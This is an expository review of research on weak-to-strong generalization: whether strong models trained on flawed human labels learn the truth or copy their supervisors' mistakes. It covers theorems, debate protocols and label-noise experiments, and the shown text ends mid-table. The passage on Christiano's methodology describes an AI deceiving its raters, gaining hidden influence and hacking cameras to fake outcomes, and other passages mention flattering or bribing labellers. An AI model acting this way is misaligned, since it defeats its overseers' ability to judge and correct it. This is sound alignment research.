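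Davis's Simplicia replied that the robot had learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, while language models get most of their abilities from pretraining. Developers then adjust them only slightly, with a KL-divergence penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. GPT-4 could list bribing the labellers as a possible strategy, but that didn't mean it was trying to maximise its reward. She expected models to flatter labellers somewhat, which seemed much less dangerous than bribing or threatening them.

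The robot is an imperfect example for both sides. It could have behaved as it did without a model of people, so a system can exploit a rater's mistake without being a human simulator. But the robot was searching for actions that a learned judge would score highly, which favours actions that exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas a student that fits a fixed set of labels doesn't search in this way.

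Wentworth's Doomimir answered that pretraining makes human errors easier to exploit, because the model has already learned about them, and that nobody had shown mathematically that staying close to the pretrained model would prevent this. A later comment in the thread, also in Doomimir's voice, explained why it might not. The KL penalty is severe only for outputs that the pretrained model would almost never produce, and internet text contains plenty of threats and promises. It also contains plenty of popular falsehoods, and the penalty doesn't favour true answers over these. If a pretrained model gives a popular false answer 30% of the time, training it to give that answer every time incurs a penalty of $\log_2(1/0.3) \approx 1.7$ bits, the same as raising a true answer from 30% to 100%.

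Simplicia's evidence for the penalty was a summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, so staying fairly close to the starting model did help. Wentworth, now speaking more for himself, objected that the experiment measured success by human ratings, so it couldn't detect errors in them. If raters share a false belief, a model that repeats it will do well in both training and evaluation. He thought experiments should measure success by a better standard than the training labels, and credited the weak-to-strong study by Burns and colleagues with doing so.

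Wentworth's objection shows why the apparent success of deployed models is weak evidence that they don't imitate their evaluators, at least on questions that the evaluators also get wrong. But his examples mostly show that models can learn human errors and that people may not notice, not that a model fine-tuned on a limited number of labels will learn a given error before its developers stop training. Davis's appeal to the details of training also needs evidence that those details make models more likely to learn the truth.

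Christiano and colleagues treated early stopping as another penalty on complexity, with the same counterexample as the other penalties. If the translation is more complicated than a model of a person, stopping early could favour the human simulator. But in experiments by Yao and colleagues, student models lost accuracy with longer training, which suggests that they learned some of the task before they learned their supervisor's mistakes.

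Another commenter on Davis's dialogue thought that well-chosen early stopping could probably prevent stronger students from getting worse on most tasks. But their performance would level off, because developers would have to stop training so early. Performance could still fall if larger models began to learn the supervisor's errors faster than the task. Developers would also need a way to choose when to stop, such as testing on a similar task for which they have reliable labels.

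## The case that a capable student will learn the truth

The case for expecting the student to learn the truth instead of imitating its supervisor is that training on weak labels mostly elicits what the student already knows. If the student learned the supervisor's intended concept in pretraining, even labels with many mistakes can identify it.

### Choosing among concepts the student already has

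Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, so people don't have to teach it to assess code.

A rough calculation shows that a student could pick out the right concept from few labels. Suppose the student has a million yes-or-no concepts. One gives the true answers, and each of the others agrees with it on a random half of cases. The supervisor is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to any of the concepts. The true concept will then match about 80% of the labels, and each rival about 50%. The chance that a particular rival matches at least as many of $n$ labels as the true concept is at most $0.9^n$, so with 175 labels the chance that any rival does is below 1%.

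The calculation leaves out the pessimists' rival hypothesis, that the student learns to predict what this supervisor would say, which matches every label. Burns and colleagues themselves note that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The elicitation argument therefore needs a reason why training would lead the student to the truth before it learns to predict the supervisor.

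One reason a capable student might learn the truth is that truth is useful for prediction. Accurate text tends to continue accurately, so a language model can predict better by tracking whether what it has read so far is true. Networks often encode useful features simply, for example as a direction in activation space, and simple features are easy to learn in training.

Truth also has logical structure, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. A method called contrast-consistent search uses this property to look for a truth-like feature without labels. However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's test, so consistency alone doesn't identify truth.

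Even so, a model may have only a handful of features that behave like truth, perhaps its own conclusion, what people would say, and one or two others. Choosing among four takes two bits of information. Questions that no person can answer might supply those bits, because the model's prediction of what people would say should be close to fifty-fifty, while its own conclusion could be confident. This helps only where people know that they don't know the answer, because where they are confidently wrong, both features give confident answers.

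A model trained to predict human text might also never work out its own answer to a question people get wrong, because that answer would not help it predict what they write. Optimists reply that developers can make the correct answer useful for prediction by including several hard questions with correct answers in the prompt. A good predictor should then expect the next answer to be correct as well, and will have to work it out.

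### Natural abstractions

Elicitation requires the student's concepts to resemble the supervisor's. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect that they will. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
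3. Many different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for instance, is made of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. A person and a neural network that predict gearboxes well should both have found that angle useful.

In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth added that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning no two are arbitrarily close together. He thinks this is how one person can learn what another means by a word from a modest number of examples. Discreteness would also help a student trained on flawed labels, because the labels would only have to come close to the intended concept if no other natural concept were right beside it.

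Wentworth allows that a mind may not use every natural abstraction; a tribe on an island near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim, which researchers at the time lacked the tools to test. One commenter found it more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", since ideas of justice probably depend on human instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another pointed out that cultures and academic fields already disagree about concepts, even though human brains are much alike.

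The hypothesis also supports the rival concept, which is the larger gap for weak-to-strong generalization. People's beliefs affect much of what happens in the world, so learning "what people think" as well as "what is true" helps a model predict well. Wentworth agreed in the same discussion that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he put the chance that deep learning would produce aligned AI on its existing course at about 10%.

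### A student with no model of its supervisor

The student might also learn the truth because it has no accurate model of its supervisor. A Bayesian student gives each of its hypotheses a probability and updates these probabilities as labels arrive. If none of the hypotheses is exactly right, the student will come to favour the one that predicts the labels best.

Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time. The table shows the average number of bits per label needed to encode the supervisor's answers under four hypotheses, where lower is better.

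| Hypothesis about the labels | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" are equally likely | 1.00 |
| The correct answer, with 1% random slips | 0.68 |
| The correct answer, with 10% random slips | 0.47 |
| The correct answer, except where this supervisor tends to go wrong | 0.20 |

A student that has only the first two hypotheses will settle on the second. The supervisor makes ten times as many mistakes as that hypothesis predicts, but the student has no better explanation, so it treats them as an unusual run of slips. Its own answers will be correct about 99% of the time.

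Adding the third hypothesis makes the student better at predicting labels without changing which answer it assigns the highest probability. If it always gives that answer, it will be right every time. If it instead samples answers according to its probabilities, it will be wrong 10% of the time, like the supervisor.

The fourth hypothesis is the pessimists' case, in which the supervisor is usually wrong on a recognisable tenth of questions, as in the earlier example. A student that has this hypothesis will eventually copy those mistakes. Developers could delay this by limiting the labels' total weight, roughly as early stopping does.

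A student can know far more than its supervisor and still lack the fourth hypothesis. Suppose a supervisor answers half of the questions by one rule and half by another, switching between them in some complicated way. A student may have both rules among its hypotheses but not the one that describes the switching, so being stronger than the supervisor is not enough to imitate it. But a much stronger student that has seen enough labels will eventually be able to describe the switching too. This explanation of weak-to-strong generalization therefore works best when the gap between supervisor and student is moderate, and it is less reassuring about models that know people very well.

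### Errors the student can't represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a version of this idea for numerical predictions scored by squared error. In the simplest case, developers train only the last layer of a pretrained network, so the student can output any weighted sum of the network's features. The theorem assumes that one of these sums gives the correct answer on every input.

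In an essay-marking example, $q$, $l$ and $h$ stand for an essay's quality, its length and the neatness of its handwriting. They are independent, and each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The true score is $q$, but the supervisor gives $q + l + 2h$, so the supervisor's error is $l + 2h$, with an average square of 1² + 2² = 5.

The student reads typed copies, so it has features for quality and length but not for handwriting. If it predicts $aq + bl$, its average squared difference from the supervisor's scores is

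$$(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 4.$$

Training minimizes this by setting $a = b = 1$, so the student learns $q + l$, with a mean squared error of 1. It copies the length error in full but drops the handwriting error, which it cannot reproduce. If the supervisor's whole error of 5 had come from length, the student's error would also have been 5.

The general result is

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

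where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Here it is 4, and 5 − 4 = 1. The proof is geometric. The student is the closest point to the supervisor among the predictions it can make. If those predictions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

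Charikar and colleagues found that students' gains closely tracked the misfit, both in simulations and in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. Swapping the two models turned the gain into a loss of about the same size. The same happened without a swap when the larger network had too little pretraining data and learned worse features than the smaller one. So a student's strength here depends on the quality of its features, not its size. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models. It also relaxed the convexity requirement by letting the student mix several models, though this adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

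This theorem is consistent with the example of the two answer keys. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and suppose the student can output any mixture of key A and key B. It fits the supervisor's labels best by answering ½ on every contested question. The contested questions are a fifth of the total, so the student's squared error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 whichever key is correct, compared with the supervisor's 0.1. The student beats its supervisor only by hedging, so the guarantee would disappear if it had to answer yes or no.

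Ruling out the rival key also requires assuming that the student can't represent any of the supervisor's error. The misfit can't show whether this holds, because it includes only the part of the error that the student left out. Checking it requires correct labels, as does checking that the student can represent the truth. This further assumption is doubtful for human supervisors, since a model pretrained on human text probably has features for length, confident tone and other things that sway raters. It also becomes less plausible as students improve, since a student that could see the handwriting, for example, would copy that error too.

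### Mistakes that neighbouring cases outvote

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restrict the student differently, by assuming that it mostly gives the same answer to neighbouring cases, such as a text and its paraphrases. They call this property robustness.

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as negative whenever they contain the word "horrible". One positive review praises a film about "a horrible war", so the supervisor mislabels it. Two paraphrases of the review say "a terrible war" instead, and the supervisor correctly labels both as positive. A student that is robust to paraphrasing must give all three the same label. Positive fits the supervisor's labels best, because it disagrees with only one of them instead of two, so the student that chooses it also corrects the supervisor's mistake.

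Now suppose all three say "horrible". The student can call them all negative and fit the labels perfectly. If two say "horrible" and one says "terrible", the best fit is still to call all three negative, so the student adds a mistake that the supervisor didn't make.

The second condition, expansion, requires the data to resemble the first situation. Among cases with the same true answer, take any large enough group of correctly labelled ones that a student might get right. If the group makes up a share $p$ of the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than a share $cp$ of the mislabelled ones. A robust student that is right about the first group is then right about these neighbours too. For a fully robust student that fits the labels well enough, Lang and colleagues prove that

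$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of cases and the student disagrees with 10% of the labels, $c = 0.9$ guarantees a true error of at most 6.5%. With $c = 0.5$ the bound is 12.5%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

They tested this on film reviews with a supervisor that counted only the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a simple classifier that used the features of a pretrained language model. The table gives the student's worst result over five training runs.

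| True class of review | Supervisor's error | Estimated $c$ | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and none, on balance, on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. It also did much better than chance on reviews that the supervisor couldn't label because neither word was more frequent, with error rates of 16% and 29%. That is encouraging for alignment, where people will have to leave many cases unlabelled. A student that only counted words could have fitted the labels perfectly by relying on the same two words, but it would then have had no basis for labelling the other reviews.

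Expansion is the assumption that rules out the two-truths construction. If it held strongly enough under both answer keys, the same student would beat its supervisor under both, which the lower bound rules out for yes-or-no answers. So at most one key can have the required arrangement of neighbours. But finding out which one requires sorting cases by whether the supervisor got them right, which Lang and colleagues did using true labels. They also estimated $c$ with a heuristic, because searching every possible group is impractical.

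For human supervision, a developer could make the same check only on tasks where someone knows the answers. Expansion may well fail on other tasks, because a reviewer who accepts a flawed argument will probably also accept a paraphrase of it, and most neighbours of a mistake would then be mistakes too. Expansion is more likely to hold if the reviewer was misled by something incidental, such as a single word.

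### What pretraining has to supply

These theorems take the student's features as given. Two papers from May 2026 examine where those features come from and how training on weak labels uses them.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data varies most, and the student starts from there. A random starting direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the true one. For the hard concepts they consider, a student that starts there makes no progress, even with true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

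If pretraining starts the student close enough to the truth and the training steps are small, the squared distance remaining after training is at most about $2\phi^2/\mu^2$. Here $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort a training step on average, and $\mu$ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student towards the truth. Doubling $\phi$ therefore quadruples this bound. For the three kinds of network analyzed, the proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the truth, but in simulations the student could start up to about 50 degrees away.

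They then trained students from saved stages of two language models' pretraining, 154 for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. The students learned from a smaller model's judgements of which responses were more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest stages, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones did better, until the gains levelled off. Success also rose with how well a simple linear classifier could predict the right answer from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in success, and it was a better predictor than the model's pretraining loss. This is good evidence that the student needs to represent the task before it sees the weak labels. It doesn't show that the student will prefer the truth to a supervisor's opinion when it represents both equally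 well.

In this theory, the limit on $\phi$ ensures that two different candidates for the truth can both satisfy the assumptions only if they are close together, since the student ends up near each of them. Calculating $\phi$ requires comparing training on the supervisor's labels with training on true labels. Developers can do this in a simulation, but not for human judgements that nobody can check.

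*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student that knows the correct direction lies in a small subspace but not which direction it is. The student generates its own inputs, mostly within this subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The number of training steps needed depends on the size of the subspace, not that of the much larger space around it. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, many of the relevant neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction within 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect.

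The neurons for a second, related task kept their alignment of about 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels, with inputs drawn from the whole space, still hadn't taught the model the first task after 20 million steps and had pulled many of the second task's neurons towards it. Awano and Suzuki count the student's result as weak-to-strong generalization because the student learns the supervisor's task while keeping abilities that the supervisor lacks.

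That is elicitation, but not correction of the supervisor's mistakes. The proof assumes that the supervisor's neurons already point almost exactly in the true direction, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will get closer than the supervisor did. The same assumption rules out two clearly different truths, since the supervisor can't be nearly aligned with both. Checking the assumption requires knowing the true direction, and where people can't judge the work, they don't know whether their judgements are nearly right.

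## Whether an adversary is a fair model of human supervisors

The positive results all assume something about the supervisor's mistakes, while the lower bound assumes only that there aren't too many of them. How much the lower bound matters therefore depends on what human mistakes are like. Learning theorists model errors as anything from random coin flips to the choices of a deliberate opponent, and human mistakes resemble different models on different questions.

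### From slips to manipulation

| How the errors arise | Human failing | What a student can hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong | Slips, such as clicking the wrong button | The truth, given enough labels |
| The chance of error varies from case to case but stays below one half | Hard or ambiguous cases | The truth, though finding it may take far more computation |
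| Errors follow a simple rule, and most labels are wrong where it applies | Shared biases | The truth elsewhere, but where the rule applies only if something besides the labels favours it |
| An opponent chooses which labels are wrong, up to a fixed share | Manipulation | No guarantee of beating the supervisor |

Slips are the easiest errors to deal with. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) reviews what a student can achieve when the correct labels follow a linear rule, which adds up weighted features of a case and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If every label is wrong with the same probability $\nu$, and $\nu$ is below one half, a fast algorithm can find the rule. The paper's bounds imply that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\nu)^2$, so raising the error rate from 10% to 40% multiplies that number by 16.

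People are usually wrong more often on hard cases than on easy ones. The standard model, called bounded or Massart noise, gives each case its own error probability and caps them all at a limit below one half. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) lists computational difficulty, ambiguity and random factors as possible sources of such errors. The limit means that most people would label any given case correctly, and Balcan and Haghtalab note that researchers often make this assumption about crowdsourced labels. If 101 people label a hard case independently, each with a 40% chance of error, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

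Hard cases can still make the true rule computationally difficult to find. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast method that needs about as many labels under bounded noise as the best known methods need for random slips. But its guarantee depends on the error rate for the hardest cases. Suppose people are wrong on 40% of the hardest tenth of cases and 2% of the rest. The true rule disagrees with 5.8% of their labels, but the method guarantees only an answer that disagrees with at most about 40% of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that a broad class of fast algorithms can't do better. This difficulty comes from searching through all linear rules without a starting point. A pretrained student that already has a modest number of candidate concepts could instead compare how well each one fits the labels.

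When people guess on a case, their error rate reaches one half and their labels carry no information about the correct answer. Guessing can therefore produce the two-answer-key example without an adversary. Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 800 easy questions and flips a coin on 200 hard ones. About 10% of the labels will be wrong, and the labels on the hard questions will match key A and key B about equally often. However, the supervisor's ignorance doesn't make it plausible that key B is correct.

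When each person's chance of error is above one half, adding more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose each of the 101 people has a 60% chance of getting a case wrong, perhaps because they all trust answers with detailed citations. The majority will then be wrong about 98% of the time. A student that learns the most common label for such cases will learn the bias, and a simple bias is easy to learn. An adversary's mistakes might do less damage in practice if the student can find no pattern in them, because it may then treat them as noise. The table ranks the errors by how well a student can do in the worst case, not by how much harm they usually do.

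An opponent who can choose which labels to corrupt makes learning hard even when the corrupted share is small. Balcan and Haghtalab describe a result by Guruswami and Raghavendra that even when some linear rule fits the data almost perfectly, finding one that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The student may also need on the order of 100 times as many labels to get within one percentage point of the best rule. Assumptions about the inputs also help here. For instance, if the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, a fast algorithm can keep the error within a constant multiple of the share of labels the opponent corrupts.

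*Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) explains that much of the difference comes from the power to choose which cases to corrupt, which an adversary lacks under bounded noise. Human errors aren't spread randomly across cases, since people tend to get the same kinds of question wrong, but nobody has placed those errors where they would do the most damage.

### The answer keys with a prior

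Suppose that the student in the answer-key example puts 99% on key A, perhaps because of what it learned in pretraining, and follows A on all 200 contested questions. Suppose also that the world obeys this prior, so that A is the true key in 99% of such situations. The student's expected error is then

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002,$$

compared with 0.1 for the supervisor. If B is true, the student's error is 0.2, twice the supervisor's. The theorem still holds, because the larger of the student's two possible errors is above 0.1. It just has little influence on the average.

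More generally, if A is true with probability $q$, a student that follows A has an expected error of $0.2(1-q)$, which is below the supervisor's whenever $q$ is more than one half. The student's confidence in A doesn't appear in the formula. If A is true only 40% of the time, a student that follows A has an expected error of 0.12 even if it is 99% sure of A, and it would do better to copy its supervisor.

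Optimists and pessimists can therefore both accept the theorem. They disagree about which hypotheses a pretrained student is likely to learn and how often those hypotheses are true.

The pessimists also worry less about key B than about an exact copy of the supervisor, mistakes included. In the earlier calculation of message lengths, odds of 99 to 1 are worth about 6.6 bits, which is enough to decide between A and B because both keys fit the labels equally well. The copy fits better than either. Treating the supervisor's 100 mistakes in the 1,000 labels as random adds about 469 bits to the message, so A gives the shorter message only if the copy takes at least 469 bits more to describe. Random mistakes take roughly that many bits to describe, but a common misconception may take fewer.

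So a student's prior has to favour the truth over two rivals, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Knowing a subject well could lead a student to consider key B very improbable without making a model of human error any harder to describe.

Buck Shlegeris's post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes two reasons for expecting a bad outcome. People often confuse them, and Shlegeris admits to having done so too. One is that something is searching for the bad outcome. If an AI with bad aims proposes actions to a team of human reviewers, it will look for a harmful action that they will miss, so such actions are a danger even if they are rare. The other is that most possible outcomes are bad, so even a process with no preference for bad outcomes will probably produce one.

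The risk from training by gradient descent depends on how common bad models are among those it might find, not on whether any exist, because gradient descent does not search for the most harmful model. Shlegeris argues that if half the models that training might find were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Turning the lower bound into a prediction therefore requires a further argument that the combinations of truth and errors on which a student fails are common. The argument from predictable human errors is an attempt to show that they are.

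### Worst-case analysis as a research method

Researchers also have a reason to assume the worst even if they don't predict that it will happen. Shlegeris compares this reasoning to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work when nobody is reading them.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes his alignment research as alternating between proposing a training algorithm and telling a story about how it could lead to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He discards or changes the algorithm if he finds even one plausible story, and he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

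In one of Christiano's examples, people rate videos predicting the results of an AI's plans, and the AI picks plans whose videos should get high ratings. He describes how the AI could find a plan to gain influence in ways people can't see, hack the cameras and show a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. He thinks this is pretty likely eventually but "far from certain", and says it might take a long time. He still discards the method, because nothing he knows rules this failure out.

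He does test the stories. One had an AI predict everything by simulating physics in detail, which he realised is impossible if the simulation has to include the computer running it. But the same failure reappeared in a more realistic version, where the AI reasoned more roughly about some parts of the world.

Christiano and colleagues turned this procedure into a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. A counterexample counts only if the model understands a question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. The Alignment Research Center's announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

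Christiano works this way mainly because it is faster. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can do it with simple, extreme examples. If they can't think of a way for an algorithm to fail, it should also have a good chance of working on future systems, even though nobody knows what those will look like or when they will arrive. If they could find a failure for every strategy, he expected them to identify some simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which would be useful to know.

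Critics object that this procedure rejects methods that would work, since almost any method fails in some coherent story. They add that researchers who keep ruling out simple methods because of speculative dangers will end up studying contrived ones, when experiments might have shown that a simple method was fine. For example, whether a pretrained model will learn to predict its raters during fine-tuning depends on details of training that researchers can study now.

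Christiano favours doing theory and experiments in parallel, and thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He also answers the complaint that his stories involve unrealistically simple models by arguing that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble the simple reasoning in those stories. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on a messier mixture.

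In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski suggests a less strict version of the game, in which the builder can claim that a strategy will probably work rather than that it always will. A builder who considers a counterexample improbable then has to state the assumption that makes it so, and the breaker can attack that assumption.

These replies justify the method as a way to search for better ideas, and they leave open the possibility that a strategy it discards would have worked. Weak-to-strong generalization fails Christiano's test as soon as someone describes the vault with the glass diamond. That is a good reason for a theorist to keep looking for something better, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would fail. A developer choosing among imperfect strategies needs something closer to Demski's version.

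### A limited number of errors in unknown places

Research on AI debate has produced an assumption about human error that doesn't require mistakes to be random or the rater to be malicious. Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate model the task as a computation that occasionally uses a human judgement, and they define correctness by these judgements. The protocols can then catch a false claim with only a few human judgements, but the analyses don't account for the human being wrong.

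In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, suggested a weaker assumption. People may be wrong on some questions, and nobody knows which, but these make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\text{the human is wrong on } x] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over questions. Other methods would have to deal with any errors whose location is known.

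In the debate, Alice, one of the AI systems, argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Irving then adds a rule that lets Bob mark any questions he chooses, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. Whenever a marked question is put to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other.

This protects the debate against human error. Suppose people's mistakes happen to support a false claim. Bob can mark the questions they get wrong and correct their answers, and Alice will lose. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win only when some argument survives any set of errors of that size.

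Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so some true claims will lose. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2% and a claim depends entirely on 1% of the questions. Bob can replace all of those answers, and Alice can't win. If the claim instead has five independent lines of support, each relying on a different 1%, Bob can spoil only two of them and Alice can use another. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a closely related definition, in which a computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it receives are wrong.

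Bob's set of marked questions would be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about one question at a time, resetting it after each. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether the copy marks too many. Irving warns that the copy may have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The result also depends on whether $\mu$ describes the questions people ordinarily answer or the ones trained debaters ask them. Suppose people ordinarily answer a million questions equally often, and a debate on an unusual topic draws on only 1,000 of them. The table shows what happens if $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

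| Where the 1% applies | Questions Bob may mark | What must be true of people |
|---|---|---|
| The million ordinary questions | 10,000, enough to cover all 1,000 in the debate | They are right on 99% of ordinary questions |
| The 1,000 questions in the debate | 10 | They are right on 99% of the questions that debaters choose |

If the 1% applies to ordinary questions, the assumption may be reasonable, but Bob can replace every human answer in the debate, so Alice cannot defend any claim that depends on them. If it applies to the debate's own questions, Alice has a real chance of defending a true claim. However, a low error rate on ordinary questions is no evidence for this assumption, because the debaters may have learned to steer towards questions that people get wrong. Even without Bob's rule, people could be right on 99.9% of the million questions and wrong on all 1,000 in the debate.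 Measuring $\varepsilon$ is also a problem where nobody has the correct answers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) finds a similar limit for debate. It gives a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees and proves that the protocol is instance-optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol can do better on a given problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

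For a student trained on a fixed set of labels, Irving's assumption is the same as the assumption behind the two answer keys, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\eta$. By itself, it therefore can't guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor. Debate can get more out of the same assumption because Alice may be able to support a claim with different questions, whereas the student can't choose which questions its supervisor has answered.

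### Labels collected before training

Several parts of the adversarial model fit labels that people write before training. Even when the overall error rate is low, errors can cluster on particular kinds of case, and developers may not know which. Most people will be wrong on some of those cases, so collecting more labels from similar people won't help.

The opponent's strategy describes human raters much less well, since they aren't trying to make two candidate truths look equally likely. They also can't adapt their mistakes to what the student learns, because the labels already exist when training starts. Kearns and Li's opponent can even replace the inputs, which developers normally choose themselves. Raters who guess may accidentally produce labels that match two answer keys equally often, but this gives a knowledgeable student no reason to find the wrong key plausible. For human labels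 collected before training, the case for pessimism has to rest on shared biases that the student can predict, and the proofs about opponents add little to it.

An opponent can still influence labels that are collected in advance. Someone could tamper with them, or people could be labelling answers from a model already trained to win human approval. Such a model may have learned to produce answers that raters misjudge, much as trained debaters may find the questions that people get wrong. A similar problem arises after labelling if developers train a policy to score well with a judge that learned from the labels.

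## What happens when accuracy stays fixed and the errors change

If human labels are dangerous because a student can predict their mistakes, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when one supervisor's mistakes are easier to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by holding the supervisor's error rate constant and changing which answers it got wrong.

### Mistakes that a student can copy exactly

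The simplest test used linear probes, classifiers that answer a question by taking a weighted sum of numbers from inside a network. Burns and colleagues ran science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, a list of numbers for each question. Each weak supervisor was a probe that could use only the first part of the list, while its student could use more of it. The student could give the extra numbers a weight of zero, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. Each supervisor learned from true labels on 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

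The students barely improved on their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which can happen only if they made some of the same mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 85%. Both can be right on at most 70%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 15%.

Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the true labels until the error rate matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

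A third version mixed the two kinds of error. The supervisor was a probe that used the first 300 numbers, and Burns and colleagues added varying amounts of random noise to its labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the noise.

This result makes PGR harder to use as a measure of success. Suppose the 300-number supervisor is right 80% of the time and random noise then flips a quarter of its labels, so that 65% of the final labels are correct. If the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets back to 80% has a PGR of (80 − 65)/(90 − 65) = 0.6, although it may not have corrected any of the supervisor's systematic errors. Human labels also contain both slips and shared biases, so a student could do much better than individual raters just by averaging out their slips.

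### Six ways to be equally wrong

Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned whole models on several language datasets. For each dataset they made six sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model.

| Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn in order to copy the errors |
|---|---|
| The ones the weak model gets wrong | How the weak model goes wrong |
| A random selection | Nothing general, since there is no pattern |
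| Those on the longest prompts | To reverse its answer when the prompt is long |
| Those on the shortest prompts | To reverse its answer when the prompt is short |
| Those the strong model is least sure of after training on true labels | To reverse its answer on doubtful cases |
| Those the strong model gets right with most confidence | To reverse its answer on the clearest cases |

PGR varied widely between these sets. If the errors fall on the longest fifth of the prompts, the rule "give the true answer, but reverse it when the prompt is long" fits every label, whereas no such rule exists for a random fifth. By the earlier description-length argument, the length rule is short enough to be worth learning after a modest number of examples.

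The last two patterns depend on the strong model itself, so the same labels could be easy for one student to copy and hard for another. Burns and colleagues also warn that it is trivial to choose errors, such as random ones, from which students generalize well, but that these differ greatly from the human errors that matter for alignment.

The most extreme test kept the labels the same and changed only how easy they were to predict. In the main experiments, larger students had copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. To test what might happen with future models that predict people easily, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question. It gave the supervisor's answer, as "I think this is correct" or "incorrect", and then asked for the student's opinion, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading it.

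| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
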